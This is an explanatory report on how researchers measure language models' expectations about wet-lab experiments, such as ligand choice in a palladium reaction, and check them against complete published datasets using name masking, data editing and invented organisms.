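# What language models expect of laboratory experiments, and where published results contradict them

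## What does it mean for a language model to have a belief about an experiment?

Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chemists and biologists now ask them which reagents to combine, which protein variant to make, and which experiment to run next. The answers imply expectations about how physical samples will behave, and published measurements sometimes contradict those expectations.

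In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find good conditions for a reaction in which a palladium catalyst joins two carbon atoms. The palladium needs a ligand, a molecule that binds to it and affects how it reacts, and the models had twelve to choose from. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept recommending X-Phos, which chemists cite widely for this family of reactions. The best ligand in the published data was the obscure CgMe-PPh, which GPT-5.4 rarely chose.

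Finding the mismatch required no new reactions, because Shields and colleagues had already measured the yield of every combination of the available options for *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (2021). Each measured yield is a *wet-lab outcome*, meaning a result that comes from physical samples and not from a simulation. A *design* is a concrete proposal of what to make or test. In this reaction, a design consists of one ligand, one base, one solvent, one concentration and one temperature, which gives 12 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 possible designs. For a protein, a design might name the amino acid at each of four positions.

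A model's *prior* is what it expects of an experiment before it sees any of the results. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measure it by giving the model a hypothesis (for example, that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cancer cell line) and asking how probable it is, without providing any evidence. In Akke and colleagues' work, the prior shows up in the first batch of designs, which the model proposes before it has seen any results.

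A language model's priors can help it choose experiments. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, replayed optimisation campaigns on six published reaction datasets. On the five with a single target, leading models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that picks each new experiment from the results so far. Their advantage was larger where good conditions were rare. Across seven datasets, Akke and colleagues found that including chemical context in the prompt helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments on average, but the uncertainty range includes no benefit. So the priors seem to contain some real chemical knowledge, though how much depends heavily on the reaction.

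### Expectations without a table of results

A language model probably doesn't have room to store most of the experimental results in its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this with an older estimate to give a range of two to four bits. At 3.6 bits, a model with eight billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text came to about seven terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Text compresses well, so this ratio overstates the shortage of space, but compression doesn't eliminate it.

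What a model does after it reaches capacity matters more for experiments. On ordinary text, the models in that study memorised specifics until they reached capacity, then began to replace them with general patterns. Such patterns let a model add two numbers whose sum it has never seen. The chemical equivalent would be a model that has read a lot about bulky, electron-rich ligands in palladium reactions and expects a new one to work too.

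Lei and Cooper (2025) describe such a pattern in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave Meta's Llama models prompts about the chemical elements and recorded the models' internal activity. In the middle layers, activity from a prompt about an element's atomic number also revealed its group (its column in the periodic table), although the prompt never mentioned groups. They then left out one element, fitted a spiral that reflects the structure of the periodic table to the activity for the others, and used it to estimate the missing element's activity. When they replaced the real activity with this estimate, more than 70% of the model's answers were within two of the correct atomic number, so activity for the other elements was nearly enough to determine the answer. We shouldn't expect reaction yields to follow a pattern as neatly, because atomic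 numbers are exceptionally well documented and a yield depends on a combination of ingredients.

Models can also learn things that no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models trained on documents that only hinted at a hidden quantity could later state it, though results varied a lot with the prompt and the complexity of the task.

Models do sometimes memorise specific results. Akke and colleagues dropped a dataset of fewer than two hundred perovskites, a class of crystalline materials, because every model proposed one of the three best candidates in its first batch. For the other datasets, the models appeared to know the general setting but not the best candidates. A model's expectation about a ligand may therefore rest on a remembered result, a general chemical pattern, or little more than how often the ligand's name appears in favourable contexts, and the recommendation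 looks the same in all three cases.

### Three readings of a belief

On one philosophical view, a system has a belief if you can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and holds that belief. This report uses "belief" only in that sense. To test whether language models have such beliefs, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments in which the model had to judge which of two conditions would score higher. From some of the answers they inferred one number per case, meant to represent the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. The predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but did much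 worse for weak ones. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their study also did not include wet-lab experiments.

A researcher can read a belief in three places: the probability the model states, the outcome it predicts, and the options it chooses.

The most direct way to measure a model's belief is to ask for a probability ("how likely is it that this ligand gives the highest yield?"). Asking for an outcome is closer to how chemists talk, but it loses the degree of confidence, because a model at 51% and a model at 99% both answer "yes". Beliefs can also be calculated from a model's choices. Akke and colleagues count how often each option appears in a batch of proposed designs, then blend those shares with an even spread over all options, because a small batch is weak evidence about many options. With *n* options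 and *b* designs, the even spread gets weight *n*/(*n* + *b*) and the observed shares get *b*/(*n* + *b*). For example, with twelve ligands and five designs, a ligand that appears in four of the designs scores 5/17, or about 0.29, and a ligand that appears in none scores 1/17, or about 0.06.

The readings can disagree, most commonly because a choice reflects purpose as well as belief. A chemist may test a ligand she expects to fail because the result would be informative, or avoid a promising one because it is expensive. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give the example of a medical assistant that asks the patient no follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and you can't tell which from the lack of questions alone. Akke and colleagues found that in 35% of batches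 a model left out an option to which its own reasoning gave the highest belief. They used a second model to extract those beliefs from the written reasoning, so some of the gap may come from extraction errors. Overall, the two readings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

A model's choices can also reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin and colleagues tested for this by comparing cases with the same stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.4 probability of being ill. If the patients it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its choices used information that the 0.4 left out. The researchers found this in diagnosis tasks, though only to a small degree in the strongest models. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a related gap between the choice probabilities a model stated and those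 implied by its actual choices.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but didn't act on it, behaving as if mistakes had no consequences even under severe penalties. This mismatch may be fading. Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision as a probability threshold, as a table of costs and as a bet. Weaker models often acted only at higher confidence when the decision was posed as a bet, while the strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed almost no such effect.

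A model may also not have a single probability to report. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations frequently broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the chances of all possible outcomes sum to one. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and found that roughly half of the variation in the stated probability depended on which line of reasoning the model had written. A claim that "the model believes X-Phos is best" should therefore include the question asked and how many times it was asked. If only one reading is practical, the stated probability looks like a decent choice for strong models. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, a single stated probability kept over 90% of the predictive power of the full set.

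### Scoring a belief

If a model gives a probability for each hypothesis in a set with known answers, we can check its calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match how often the hypotheses turn out true, so about 70% of the hypotheses given 0.7 should hold. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones, regardless of the exact values of the probabilities. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly picked true hypothesis has a higher probability than a randomly picked false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

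The *Brier score* responds to both properties. It is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - \theta_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $\theta_i$ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better.

If half the hypotheses in a set are true, and a model gives a probability of 0.3 to every true one and 0.2 to every false one, its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. Its squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each true hypothesis and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on each false one, so its Brier score, the average, is 0.265. That is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster with no knowledge would get by always saying 0.5. Replacing every 0.3 with 0.9 and every 0.2 with 0.1 would lower the model's score to 0.01 without adding any knowledge of biology.

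Real models show a milder form of this. Igoe and colleagues built a balanced set of hypotheses from published drug-response, gene-knockout and human-genetics data, and gave models related evidence for each one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. Their probabilities tended to be too low. The even split is artificial, so a low starting guess might be less of a fault outside the benchmark. But telling the models to assume an even split improved calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse.

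Akke and colleagues report Brier scores around 0.30 for the beliefs they extracted from models' reasoning, and take this as a sign of overconfidence in the models or in the judge that read them. The scoring method probably accounts for some of this. The beliefs over twelve ligands have to sum to one, so they average 1/12, but the scoring counts a third of the ligands as good. This mismatch has less effect on the AUROC, which is about 0.6 and indicates a modest ability to rank the ligands.

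### What a contradiction could mean

In a *literature-divergent case*, a model's prediction or design contradicts an already published result. GPT-5.4's choice of ligand is an example, and there are three possible explanations for such cases.

- A *knowledge gap*: the model never learned the result, or cannot retrieve it. The storage limits above make this likely for obscure compounds. A model with only this problem should be hesitant, and showing it the result should help.
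- *Overconfidence*: the model is surer of a prediction than its record justifies. Here the contradictions would pile up among predictions with high stated probabilities.
- *Training-data distortion*: the model's expectation follows how often something is written about, or how favourably, instead of how it performs. The errors would then lean towards famous names.

These three problems can easily occur together. A model might lack the result for CgMe-PPh, recommend the ligand that chemists write about most instead, and assign it too high a probability. A single wrong recommendation isn't enough to tell which of the three problems are present.

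A fourth possibility is that the published result is wrong, or that it is right but does not apply to the conditions in question. The second explanation does not fit the ligand case, since the models were asked about the same reaction that Shields and colleagues had measured. But some published results are unreliable, and a model that disagrees with one may be correct.

In this report, "misalignment" means only a mismatch between a model's belief and a measurement. Researchers often use the word for AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, but here it does not imply bad goals or deceit. Smolin and Wilder note that deception requires knowingly misleading someone, and Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can hold an inaccurate or miscalibrated belief in good faith. Showing deceit would require other evidence, such as a model recommending X-Phos while consistently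 choosing the better ligand itself. Even that would not be conclusive, because fine-tuning (further training after the main run) can distort the probabilities a model states without any intent to deceive.

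## How do researchers check a model's proposals against published results?

A *complete dataset* is a published dataset that covers all or nearly all of a search space, like the palladium yields from Shields and colleagues. MacKnight and colleagues used another, which holds 3,696 yields, one for every combination of four electrophiles and three nucleophiles (the two molecules that join), seven bases, eleven ligands and four solvents. Ordinary papers are much less useful for checking a model's proposals, because they report the conditions that the chemists happened to try, and mostly the ones that worked. A complete dataset also includes the failures. In another dataset that MacKnight and colleagues used, about 35% of the reactions produced almost nothing.

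Such a dataset can stand in for a laboratory. For the palladium reaction with twelve ligands, the cycle that Akke and colleagues set up ran like this:

1. A program sends the model a prompt with the goal, tables of the allowed options, the remaining budget and all results so far (none in the first round).
2. The model proposes a batch of five designs.
3. The program checks that the designs exist in the dataset and are new, asks for replacements if necessary, and looks up the measured yields.
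4. The program adds the designs and their yields to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

After ten rounds, the model has received 50 of the 1,728 yields, or about 3%. It picks its first batch based on its prior expectations, while the statistical methods in the comparison pick theirs at random.

Replaying published data is cheap. MacKnight and colleagues' whole study took about 100,000 calls to language models and cost roughly $2,400. The main drawback is that a model can choose only from reactions in the dataset, so we can't learn whether it would have suggested a ligand that isn't there. A table with one yield per reaction also hides noise, since repeating a reaction usually gives a slightly different yield. One dataset in the study does include repeats (5,684 measurements of 1,920 combinations), and the optimiser received every measurement for the combination it chose.

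### Three versions of the same prompt

Akke and colleagues used seven datasets in their main comparison. Two cover palladium reactions, and two cover variants of the proteins TrpB, part of an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan, and GB1, a small protein domain that binds antibodies. Each protein has 20⁴ = 160,000 possible variants, because any of 20 amino acids can occupy each of four positions. The published data cover 99.5% of these variants for TrpB and 93.4% for GB1. The other three datasets cover 8,000 tripeptides (chains of three amino acids) that may clump together, 301 molecules for organic solar cells, and 2,121 metal mixtures that could serve as catalysts. The solar-cell dataset is the least complete, with 78% of its possible combinations. The solar-cell and tripeptide values come from computer simulations rather than wet-lab experiments.

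The five models were GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three Chinese models (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7). Each ran with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and as an agent that could consult a statistical model. The researchers ran every combination of dataset, model, prompt and mode 15 times, because luck has a large effect on a single campaign.

The prompt came in three versions, which reveal different amounts of chemistry:

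- *Full names.* The prompt describes the reaction and names every option, with a few properties of each. X-Phos, for example, appears as a very bulky, electron-rich ligand.
- *Descriptors only.* X-Phos becomes "ligand1" but keeps its listed properties.
- *Disguise.* Ligands become vehicles, bases become plants and solvents become animals. The model has to maximise an unknown score, and X-Phos might appear as "Coupe".

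All three versions use the same yields. If a model does better with full names than with descriptors, the gain comes from something it associates with those names, possibly a remembered result. If it does better with descriptors than with the disguised version, it is probably using general chemistry, such as a rule of thumb about bulky ligands. With the disguised version, it can use only its skill at searching an unfamiliar table.

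The prompts don't separate these things perfectly. The descriptor version changes more than the names, because it also describes the reaction more vaguely. For the second palladium reaction, it still gives the structures of three starting materials as text strings, which a chemist could read. Even the disguised version keeps the original numbers for temperature and concentration.

### What the knowledge was worth

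Yields and protein activities are on different scales, so Akke and colleagues convert the results of each campaign to a common score. They track the best result found so far after each round and take the area under this curve, which rewards finding a good design early. They then place the area on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best statistical}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

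Suppose the areas are 40 for random choice, 80 for the best statistical method and 70 for the model. The model's score is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75, which puts it three quarters of the way from random choice to the best statistical method. A score can go above 1 or below 0, and it becomes unstable when the statistical method barely beats random choice. If random choice had an area of 76 instead of 40, a difference of two points in the model's area would change its score by 0.5. A second score works the same way but tracks the share of the dataset's top 2% of designs that the campaign has found.

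On average, no configuration scored as high as the best statistical method. With reasoning on, the 95% interval for the models' average score was 0.66 to 0.82 with full names and 0.63 to 0.77 when the task was disguised. The models could therefore get most of their score without knowing that the task involved chemistry. Access to the statistical tool did not reliably improve their scores.

Chemical context saved about one batch of experiments on average, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 2.58 batches. That range includes both slight harm and saving a quarter of a ten-batch budget. Seven datasets is a small sample, and the results varied a lot between them. With full names, the models beat the best statistical method on the tripeptides and the solar-cell molecules but did worse than it on the others. Those two datasets are the simulated ones, though two are too few to tell whether that is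 a coincidence. In some cases the names made results worse, as with GPT-5.4's choice of ligand.

Models did better against Bayesian optimisation in the study by MacKnight and colleagues than in the one by Akke and colleagues, but the results conflict less than they appear to. Akke and colleagues compare each model with the statistical method that did best on each dataset, which a chemist couldn't identify in advance. The models did not clearly beat the average statistical method either. The choice of reactions probably matters too. Two of the six datasets in MacKnight and colleagues' earlier study cover the Suzuki coupling, a very widely used reaction that Akke and colleagues avoided partly because the models appeared to know it well. Akke and colleagues picked two palladium datasets on which the choice of search strategy made the most difference, which may have favoured methods built for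 searching.

### Catching a memorised dataset

Before relying on these comparisons, we should check that they can detect when a model is recalling published results. The perovskites that Akke and colleagues removed from the main study are a good test case. The dataset has 192 candidates, made by combining 16 organic ions, four halides and three metals, and each batch holds three. A random first batch would include one of the top three candidates about 5% of the time, but every model consistently included one in its first batch when given full names. When the researchers replaced the names with labels and kept the descriptors, this effect vanished, and the models reasoned from general properties instead.

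The models may have memorized this particular table or learned about the same materials elsewhere, but either way they needed the names to retrieve the information. On the seven main datasets, full names and descriptors often led to similar scores, which suggests that the models weren't simply recalling the answers there.

### Why hiding the property name is not enough

*Name masking*, the replacement of real names with neutral labels, only works if the model can't guess what the labels stand for. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested how much masking this takes. They gave nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families a molecule's structure as a text string and asked for its solubility in water, its lipophilicity (how strongly it prefers an oily liquid to water) or its atomisation energy (the energy needed to pull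 it apart into atoms). The datasets contain measured values for the first two properties and calculated values for the third. The models received 0, 60 or 1,000 examples.

The researchers combined three kinds of masking into six levels. One replaced the name of the property with "molecular property" or "sample property". Another flipped the sign of the values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. The third consistently swapped each character in the structure strings for a different one, which preserved the patterns but made the chemistry unreadable.

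To find out which masks stop recall, they needed values that the models certainly knew. They used 41 standard atomic weights and 45 boiling points from Wikipedia as positive controls. Their main measure takes the answers whose first digit is correct and asks how many also have the correct second digit. If a liquid boils at 78.4 °C, a rough estimate might be 72 °C, with the first digit right and the second wrong. Rough estimates get the second digit right about 10% of the time, by luck, while recalled values get it right nearly always. (A very accurate calculation would pass too.)

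| Property name | Values | Structures | Second digit correct, boiling points | Second digit correct, atomic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real name | Original | Original | 87% | 100% |
| Real name | Rescaled | Original | 52% | 77% |
| "Molecular property" | Original | Original | 83% | 100% |
| "Molecular property" | Rescaled | Original | 27% | 31% |
| "Sample property" | Original | Scrambled | 18% | – |
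| "Sample property" | Rescaled | Scrambled | 13% | – |

Hiding only the name of the property lowered the figure for boiling points from 87% to 83%. The models could still infer the property from examples, such as water paired with 100 and ethanol with 78. Recall stayed far above chance for eight of the nine models.

Rescaling the values helped more, but strong models could undo it. Suppose a set of boiling points runs from −100 to 300 °C. After the values are flipped and rescaled, water's 100 becomes 50 and ethanol's 78 becomes 55.5. A model that has memorised the original boiling points can use these two pairs to work out the conversion formula, then convert acetone's 56 °C to 61. When the prompt named the property and rescaled its values, Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 79% of second digits right, while GPT-5 mini got none right. The pooled result fell to a level that Busch and colleagues could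 not distinguish from chance only when they also scrambled the structures. They couldn't run that test on atomic weights, because each element appears only once and scrambled symbols would leave the model nothing to learn from.

The same method found no sign of recall in the three well-known datasets. Without examples, the models matched the first three digits of a value at most 0.33% of the time. They got the second digit right in 11% of cases for solubility, 12% for lipophilicity and 18% for atomisation energy, where the true digits cluster and lucky matches are more common. For antiviral measurements released after the models' training, which the researchers used as a negative control, the figure was 9%. Yet the models' solubility predictions had a median correlation of 0.78 with the measured values, so they could evidently predict solubility well without having memorised the table. Busch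 and colleagues speculate that models memorise numbers that appear as plain text on many web pages, but not numbers that circulate as data files. If that is right, many complete reaction datasets should be fairly safe to test on, though the perovskite result is a reason not to assume so.

With 1,000 examples in the prompt, the effect of masking on accuracy depended on the property. Under full masking, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.92 for solubility, but from 0.72 to 0.35 for lipophilicity. Busch and colleagues suggest at one point that such a large drop indicates contamination or shallow heuristics. This seems too harsh, because their own test found no recalled lipophilicity values. Masking more likely kept the model from using real knowledge of what makes a molecule oily. The high correlation for solubility isn't strong evidence of deep reasoning, since a simple regression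 on how often each character appears in the structure string reached 0.89.

The models did more than undo the rescaling. In a further check, the researchers transformed the solubility values with a wave-shaped function, so that knowing the true solubility was almost useless. Three leading models still reached correlations between 0.63 and 0.75, which means they had learned the new relationship from the examples.

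Masking sometimes improved predictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation for atomisation energy rose from about 0.06 to 0.44 under full masking, perhaps because the model had been relying on a wrong expectation about the property. Across models and datasets, 60 examples gave worse results than none in 19 of 27 cases, and 1,000 examples gave better results than 60 in 21 of 27. The researchers interpret this as a conflict between what the models already expected and what the examples showed. Each configuration had only two runs and 150 test molecules, so most of the smaller differences between models could be noise.

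### Changing the data instead of the names

Researchers can also keep the names unchanged, edit the published data and see whether the model's answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this for 18 questions about single-cell datasets, which record gene activity in individual cells. They excluded four other questions because the data did not support the official answer. For each of the 18, they prepared versions of the files with the evidence intact, missing or reversed. To reverse the evidence, they might move a gene's activity to a different type of cell.

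Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. They met three conditions together in only 41% of cases: they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it was about to name was missing from the file but named it anyway because it was the only option left. The benchmark gave the answer full marks. Reading a single run can't show whether an agent used the data or remembered the answer, because both can produce the same analysis.

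When Zhang and Li also hid the gene names in ten tasks about genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So when a model recognises a gene, its expectations can override the data. This isn't always a mistake, because an agent that knows a gene as a standard marker for one cell type has some reason to distrust a file that shows it in another. But it means that a correct answer on unedited data is weak evidence that the agent used the data.

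### Organisms that no paper describes

The most thorough way to rule out remembered results is to invent the subject matter. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, generate artificial organisms whose genes have names like G001 and switch one another on and off. In the standard version there are 20 genes and three observable traits, with names such as "stress-index". Each gene has an activity $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which the simulator updates until the network settles:

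$$s_i \leftarrow \sigma\left(\beta\left(\sum_j w_{ij}s_j + c_i + b_i\right)\right) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$, positive if it activates the gene and negative if it inhibits it. The terms $c_i$ and $b_i$ stand for outside signals and the gene's own bias. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ controls how sharply it does so, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise.

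A model can block, boost or dampen genes in up to 31 experiments and see how the traits respond. It then predicts the effect of changing two genes at once, a combination whose outcome it hasn't seen. In some organisms, a gene or signal is stuck in an abnormal state. The model must commit to a diagnosis before trying a repair, so it can't use a successful repair to work out the fault.

The seven models were much better at repairs than at diagnoses. On organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all the abnormal traits but scored only 0.55 out of 1 for diagnosis. In one session on an easier organism, it decided that G012 was stuck on, blocked it and brought every trait back to normal, although the real fault was that G018 was stuck off. On the eight organisms where a signal was at fault, models ran the experiment that could distinguish a stuck signal from a stuck gene in 36 of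 56 sessions, yet only one session earned even partial credit. No literature on these organisms exists, so the models can't have made such errors by remembering a misleading paper about them.

Gogleva and colleagues also tested whether the models' general expectations about biology affected their predictions. They reversed every activating and inhibiting effect in the organisms, which made no significant difference for six of the seven models, while GPT-4o did better on the reversed organisms. In a second test, they gave the genes the names of real human genes, such as TP53 and BRCA1, and found no measurable effect on the two models they tried.

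These null results are of little use for understanding priors in real laboratory work. The simulator assigns gene names at random, so knowing about TP53 gives a model no useful information about the network. The reversal test covered only healthy organisms of medium difficulty, and its uncertainty ranges allow for differences of around 0.15. An effect also had limited room to show, because a baseline that ran no experiments and always answered 0.5 scored 0.63 on such organisms, while the best models scored about 0.9. The researchers noted in November 2026 that later fixes to the software may change some of the results. LUCA can measure how well a model learns from experiments when it has no relevant results to remember, but not whether the model's expectations of real ligands or enzymes are correct or how heavily it would rely on them.

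### What masking cannot separate

There are only twenty standard amino acids, and almost any description of one gives it away. Akke and colleagues therefore kept the real amino acids in the descriptor version for both proteins and the tripeptides, and made only the task description vaguer. As a result, the descriptor version didn't mask the options at all in three of the seven datasets. The similar scores with full names and with descriptors are therefore weaker evidence that the models weren't relying on memory than they first appear. For these three datasets, comparing the versions can still show the effect of naming the protein, and for TrpB the name did shift some models' choices of amino acid.

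A bigger problem is that masking removes legitimate knowledge along with memorised results. A chemist who reads "X-Phos" can use what she knows about how it behaves in related reactions and when it tends to fail. The descriptor "very bulky, electron-rich" preserves only a little of that knowledge. If a model does worse with descriptors, it may have lost a remembered yield or the kind of expertise we want it to use. Akke and colleagues acknowledge that their full-name prompt allows both. The perovskite result is extreme enough to leave little doubt that memory played a part, but a modest drop in score is harder to interpret.

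## Which proposals have contradicted documented results?

In the supplement to their study, Akke and colleagues describe three proposals that contradict published results. The proposals concern the ligand in a palladium reaction, the make-up of an enzyme, and a metal catalyst. The researchers chose these cases to explain poor results on particular datasets, so the cases illustrate what can go wrong but not how often it happens.

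### The ligand that GPT-5.4 avoided

The palladium reaction attaches a benzene ring to an imidazole, a five-membered ring with two nitrogen atoms. Chemists call this a direct arylation because the benzene ring replaces a hydrogen atom on the imidazole, so they don't have to install a more reactive group there first. Such a reaction is a key step in the commercial synthesis that the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb developed for BMS-911543, a compound that blocks an enzyme called JAK2.

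According to the supplement to *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields and colleagues chose their twelve ligands from 70 phosphorus-based ligands in the company's library. They sorted the 70 into nine groups by computed properties and picked a few that covered the range. They left out ligands that bind palladium at two points, even though the commercial process uses one. CgMe-PPh is therefore the best of these twelve, but a better ligand may exist outside the list.

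Most of the 1,728 combinations gave little or no product. The top three all used CgMe-PPh and gave a quantitative yield, meaning practically the most product the ingredients allow. The researchers published this in February 2021, five years before the version of GPT-5.4 that Akke and colleagues tested. The answer was available in plain words as well as in a data file. *Who Will Optimize The Optimizers?* (cwagen, 2023), a blog post for chemists, quotes the article's full recipe: CgMe-PPh, one of two caesium bases, the solvent DMAc, a concentration of 0.153 M and a temperature of 105 °C. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.4's training text included either source.

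Akke and colleagues counted how often each ligand appeared in the models' designs under the three versions of the prompt:

| Model and ligand | Full names | Descriptors only | Disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, CgMe-PPh | 5.6% | 22.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4, X-Phos | 63.3% | – | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5, CgMe-PPh | 12.7% | – | 33.9% |

When given the ligands' full names, GPT-5.4 would use X-Phos in about 32 of 50 designs and CgMe-PPh, the best ligand, in about 3. Random choice among the twelve ligands would select each one about 8% of the time. GPT-5.4 therefore picked the best ligand less often than chance when it saw the names, but almost six times as often as chance when the ligands were presented as types of vehicle.

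GPT-5.4's written reasoning shows a similar imbalance. It mentioned X-Phos in 96.7% of rounds and CgMe-PPh in 22.7%, and in a fifth of campaigns it never mentioned CgMe-PPh. When it did, it often described the ligand as "unknown, high risk" but also as a possible "high-value exploration target". After naming CgMe-PPh, GPT-5.4 selected it 41% of the time, Qwen3.5 24%, and the other three models between 64% and 95%.

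### Is fame the cause?

Akke and colleagues attribute the avoidance to X-Phos being much better known. They found 2,600 Google Scholar hits for "X-Phos palladium" and 13 for CgMe-PPh. In RedPajama and C4, two public collections of text for training language models, X-Phos appears 435 times and CgMe-PPh never.

The comparison between prompts shows that the wording changed GPT-5.4's choices. The researchers reshuffled the order of the options and the substitute labels between runs, so no particular label or position can explain the gap. It is harder to show that fame caused the difference.

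OpenAI has not published GPT-5.4's training text, so the counts from RedPajama and C4 are only a rough guide to its contents. A search for one spelling also misses pages that use a ligand's systematic name or another abbreviation. More importantly, the counts cover only two ligands, which differ in their chemistry as well as in how well known they are. The prompt describes X-Phos as very bulky and electron-rich, which is what a chemist would usually look for in a palladium coupling, and CgMe-PPh as moderately bulky with mixed electronic properties. A model trained on text that mentioned neither ligand could reasonably choose X-Phos from these descriptions.

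The middle column of the table suggests that this mattered. With descriptors only, GPT-5.4 still chose CgMe-PPh less than half as often as in disguise. By this measure, the descriptors account for about 26 of the 43 percentage points between disguise and full names, and the names for the other 17. (The sentence that gives the 22.3% could also refer to X-Phos. In that case, the names would account for most of the change, which would fit better with the researchers' statement that this failure occurs only with full names.)

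A third possibility is that the models applied knowledge of a similar reaction. Akke and colleagues print a reasoning trace in which Qwen3.5 plans its first batch. The trace treats the task as a carbon–nitrogen coupling, although the published prompt describes a carbon–carbon bond. It describes X-Phos and BrettPhos as "famous" ligands for carbon–nitrogen couplings, and the batch includes both but not CgMe-PPh. This is only one trace, but it shows how a model could choose ligands by applying correct knowledge to the wrong reaction, and not simply because their names were common in its training data.

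Fame alone also doesn't easily explain why only two of the five models were affected. All five presumably learned from large amounts of web text in which X-Phos is far more common. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 showed no significant difference between disguise and full names. The 95% interval for their average difference runs from 9 percentage points in one direction to 16 in the other, so there could still be a moderate effect, though clearly not one as large as GPT-5.4's.

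GPT-5.4's gap may be so large partly because early results influence later choices. The shares in the table cover all ten rounds, so they reflect the results the model had seen as well as its prior. X-Phos works fairly well in this reaction. Another printed trace, from the middle of a Qwen3.5 campaign, lists scores of 0.83 to 0.88 for it, apparently yields as fractions of the maximum. A model that starts with X-Phos therefore gets good results and has a reason to keep using it. If it never tries CgMe-PPh, it has no results showing that CgMe-PPh works better. When the ligands are disguised, the model has no reason to avoid any of them at the start, so it is more likely to try the best one early and stay with it. A fairly mild initial preference could grow into a large difference this way. Separating the effect of the prior from the effect of the results would require the shares from the first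 batch alone.

### How chemists did on the same reaction

Shields and colleagues also tested people on these yields with an online game. The 50 players included engineers and chemists from Bristol-Myers Squibb, and students, postdoctoral researchers and professors from four universities. Each round covered five reactions, as in the models' campaigns, but the game could last up to 20 rounds. The rules barred players from looking anything up, so their starting position was much like a model's.

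The players' knowledge helped at first. According to the passage cwagen quotes, their first five reactions included conditions with a yield 15% higher, on average, than those found by random selection. But the Bayesian optimiser, which started at random, overtook them on average within three rounds. By the end, 28 of the 50 players came within 1% of the best yield and 32 within 5%, while the optimiser exceeded 99% yield in all 50 of its runs.

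This comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because most of them stopped before round 20, some because they believed they had already found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues therefore calculated an optimistic bound by assuming that everyone who stopped early would have reached a 100% yield in the next round. The players' average was then statistically indistinguishable from the optimiser's. Their true performance was probably somewhere between this bound and the raw scores.

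Most of the 28 successful players probably found CgMe-PPh, since the three best conditions all use it. The other players may have avoided it, as GPT-5.4 did, but the evidence is only suggestive. Shields and colleagues write in their supplement that human experts "may be more biased towards ligands utilized in related transformations". In the article's *Peer Review File* (2021), one referee credits them with observing that experts tended to avoid unfamiliar ligands, even when this meant overriding trends in the data. Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) also describes the optimiser as less biased than the players. All these remarks go back to the same team, and none includes a measurement of this tendency. Shields and colleagues released a table of every player's choices, so the players' use of each ligand could be counted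 and compared with GPT-5.4's 5.6%.

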